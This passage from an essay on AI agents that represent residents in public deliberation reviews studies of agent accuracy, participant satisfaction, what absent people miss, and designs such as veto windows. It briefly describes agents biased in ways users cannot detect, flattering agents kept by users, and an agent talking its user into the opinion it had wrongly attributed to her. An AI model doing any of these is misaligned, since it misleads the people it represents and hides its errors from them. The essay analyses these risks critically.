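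The errors also followed a pattern that no participant could have seen, because each agent's answer seemed reasonable on its own and the pattern appeared only when agents were compared. The agents never chose the neutral option, although people sometimes did. On a question about slowing down electric-car charging when little renewable power was available, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour.

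Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and their opinions on unfamiliar energy schemes may have varied from day to day. The study still gives a good reason not to leave all the checking to users. Ana can tell whether her agent mentioned the bus, but somebody else has to check whether a thousand agents are all slightly biased towards road charges.

### Being represented compared with taking part

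Anthis and colleagues ran the largest test of how people feel about being represented by an agent. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysed data from 746 American adults, who each went through three processes in random order. Each process divided a budget between four priorities on an AI policy topic, such as deepfakes or privacy, and no one had the same topic twice.

| Process | What the person did | Satisfaction out of 10 |
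|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Answered three questions from an AI agent, which then joined a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered three questions from an AI, which then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People therefore liked speaking for themselves best, then having an agent, then giving their opinion to a single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, a figure that matches the results of a longer questionnaire. On the ratings in the table, agents closed 53% of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

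Participants also rated both discussions as fairer than the single AI, judging, among other things, whether each process was free of bias and how much influence they had. The difference between speaking directly and having an agent speak was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, with positive values favouring speaking directly). People may still find direct discussion fairer, but probably not by much.

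However, "direct discussion" meant talking to AI agents. Participants never met each other, so the experiment can't show how an agent compares with an ordinary residents' meeting. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, about half preferred that and half preferred an agent. Some people liked being represented partly because they had struggled to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves, which would be less of a problem among neighbours.

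Satisfaction also doesn't measure fidelity. The researchers gave each agent a random cooperation score, so the less cooperative agents can't have been better likenesses on average, yet the people who had them were keener on being represented. People seem to have liked an agent that fought for them. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, but this explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between having an agent and speaking for themselves. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and even a perfectly accurate agent could not have fixed that.

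The experiment also measured whether people changed their own minds. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process, and their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with an agent. The difference was statistically significant but small. However, participants with an agent still followed the discussion and said after every round whether they liked the process so far. Someone who was at work during the meeting and never opened the transcript would have much less to react to, so the result may not apply to them.

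Also, no group divided the budget twice without going through any process. Some of the change must be ordinary inconsistency. If that accounted for ten points, direct discussion would have changed people by 5.4 points and agents by 3.9, a much bigger relative difference.

### What an absent person misses

Any loss of this kind matters because many theorists value deliberation for its effects on the people who take part. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise this objection even to AI representatives that work well. They first object that such systems extrapolate from an early survey and so treat people's preferences as fixed. Developers could solve that by asking people for updates. But an agent can't give Ana the experience of meeting someone who disagrees with her, seeing the issue from that person's side and changing her mind as a result. Lazar and Manuali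 think this experience is valuable in itself, even if the decision would be the same without it.

Suppose Ana's agent hears about the boy with asthma and reports that she would probably accept a compromise. The meeting might then reach the same result as if she had been there. But Ana wouldn't know about the boy, and his mother would have explained his illness to a piece of software. If Ana and the mother met at the bus stop the next day, they would understand each other no better than before.

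Lazar and Manuali add that nobody can develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent, and that a fair procedure helps people accept defeat. If Ana had argued against the charge and watched it pass, she would at least have seen why she lost. They also doubt that agents would think as diversely as the people they represent or bring out the same information. In a real argument, people look for facts that help their side, and some propose ideas nobody held at the start.

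Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion, though they are more optimistic about AI. They want it to summarise debates, translate, point out where people agree and help them express themselves, but not to take over citizens' responsibilities. In their view, people have to take part themselves to become more empathetic, change their minds and practise justifying themselves to others. They also worry that people who let AI form their opinions will get worse at reasoning for themselves.

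The objection is strongest when a meeting exists to reconcile people who have to live together. It is weaker when a city only needs to know who a timetable would affect, because an agent can supply that. The objection also shouldn't rest on comparing agents with an ideal discussion. Most of the movement in policy views at America in One Room had faded ten months later, and many real meetings don't bring people closer. Listening may also have some of the same effect as speaking, since silent participants in Goyal and colleagues' student groups shifted along with the rest. If so, Ana could recover part of what she missed by reading what her neighbours said, though a summary by her own agent would be a poor substitute.

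### When the alternative is no voice at all

But Ana was never going to attend the meeting. The fair comparison for her is between sending an agent and having nobody mention the late bus. Enríquez and colleagues themselves point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and speaking skills, and leave out shift workers, working parents and people who aren't fluent in the language.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that agents that know their users' preferences could attend public processes for them and represent those preferences much more fully, though people might not want AI to replace them entirely. Lazar and Manuali concede that if agents were faithful and their judgements could be combined fairly, people might get some of the benefits of participatory democracy with very little effort, and they think the experiment is worth running. They still conclude that AI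 representatives seem a bad idea in principle.

This reply works best for people who would otherwise stay silent, but they may also get the least accurate agents, as the poorest and least educated people did in Park and colleagues' tests. A city that used agents to reach these residents would have to spend more time interviewing them and checking the results, or the agents would mostly misrepresent them.

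Agents could also reduce attendance. Suppose 40 residents normally come to a meeting. With agents, 400 might take part, but only 20 in person. The city would know more about what residents want, but fewer residents would meet anyone who disagreed with them. Officials might also stop holding meetings in the evening, since anyone who couldn't come at noon could send an agent. These effects would appear only after people get used to agents, so one-off experiments can't detect them.

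Enríquez and colleagues would rather make it easier for people to take part themselves. Ana could record a two-minute message on her break, and an AI could translate it and send her a summary of the replies that evening. For a single decision about a road charge, that is better than an agent speaking for her, because the words are hers and she finds out what people thought of them. It would not work for dozens of decisions a week.

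### Dividing the work

A person can delegate part of a task and keep the rest. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday tasks, with each person rating nine. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision. People who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. None of the tasks was political, but someone who enjoys arguing at residents' meetings may well want less automation there too.

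But people's preferences can conflict with results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the chips and earned a bonus for increasing the value of their holdings. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's proposed move, and in a third an AI delegate could move for the player. Players could always ignore the AI. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and the rest wanted none of them.

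Only groups with the delegate seemed to do better than groups without AI, and that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They think the adviser helped less because players ignored or changed its suggestions. Players changed about 29% of the offers they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger.

The game left out the main reason for review, so this result is not a strong argument for letting agents act without review. The researchers had assigned the value of every chip, so the AI had exact information about what each player wanted. Ana's agent has to estimate how much she values an earlier bus, and her changes to its drafts are some of the best evidence it can get.

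Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts and the person then has some time to veto its action. Ana's agent could vote tonight, and the vote would become final after two days unless she objected. She could object after her shift, but the design again treats silence as consent, and few Habermolt users ever objected to anything. If unconfirmed votes lapsed instead, the people with the least time would lose their votes most often. A sensible rule would depend on what the vote was based on. If the agent voted for a position Ana had stated herself, the vote could stand unless she objected. If it voted on a prediction about something she had never considered, or against what she had told it, the vote should lapse unless she confirmed it.

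Another arrangement is to let the agent speak and leave the vote to the person, since discussion takes up most of the evening and voting takes only a minute. Ana's agent could explain the problem with the bus and then send her the final proposal with the best arguments on each side. She would still make the decision, but the city would have to hold the ballot open until she finished work.

An agent could also represent Ana's present views in public and challenge them in private. Tonight it would oppose the charge, because she does. Afterwards it would tell her what the boy's mother said and ask whether she still opposes it. If she changed her mind, the agent would present her new view at the next meeting. The public would get a faithful delegate whose statements anyone could check with Ana, and she would do the reflecting that an idealising agent would have to imagine.

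Some evidence suggests that private questioning can help. Enríquez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Enríquez in which an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their views without giving them any new information. They became less extreme and more cooperative towards the other party, and felt no less in control than other participants. But the same paper cites experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally slanted. Users may therefore switch off an agent that challenges them properly and keep one that flatters them. A company that wanted to keep its customers would have a reason to offer the flattering kind.

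Combining the two jobs also creates a conflict of interest. The chatbot experiments on policy opinions showed that a short conversation can change people's views even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. An agent that had misread Ana could therefore talk her into the opinion it had attributed to her, and its record would look perfect. A safer design would have the agent pass on her neighbours' own words instead of composing arguments, and have a separate system ask her what she thinks before and after she reads them. She could also write back to the boy's mother herself, which would give them some of the contact they missed while she was at work.
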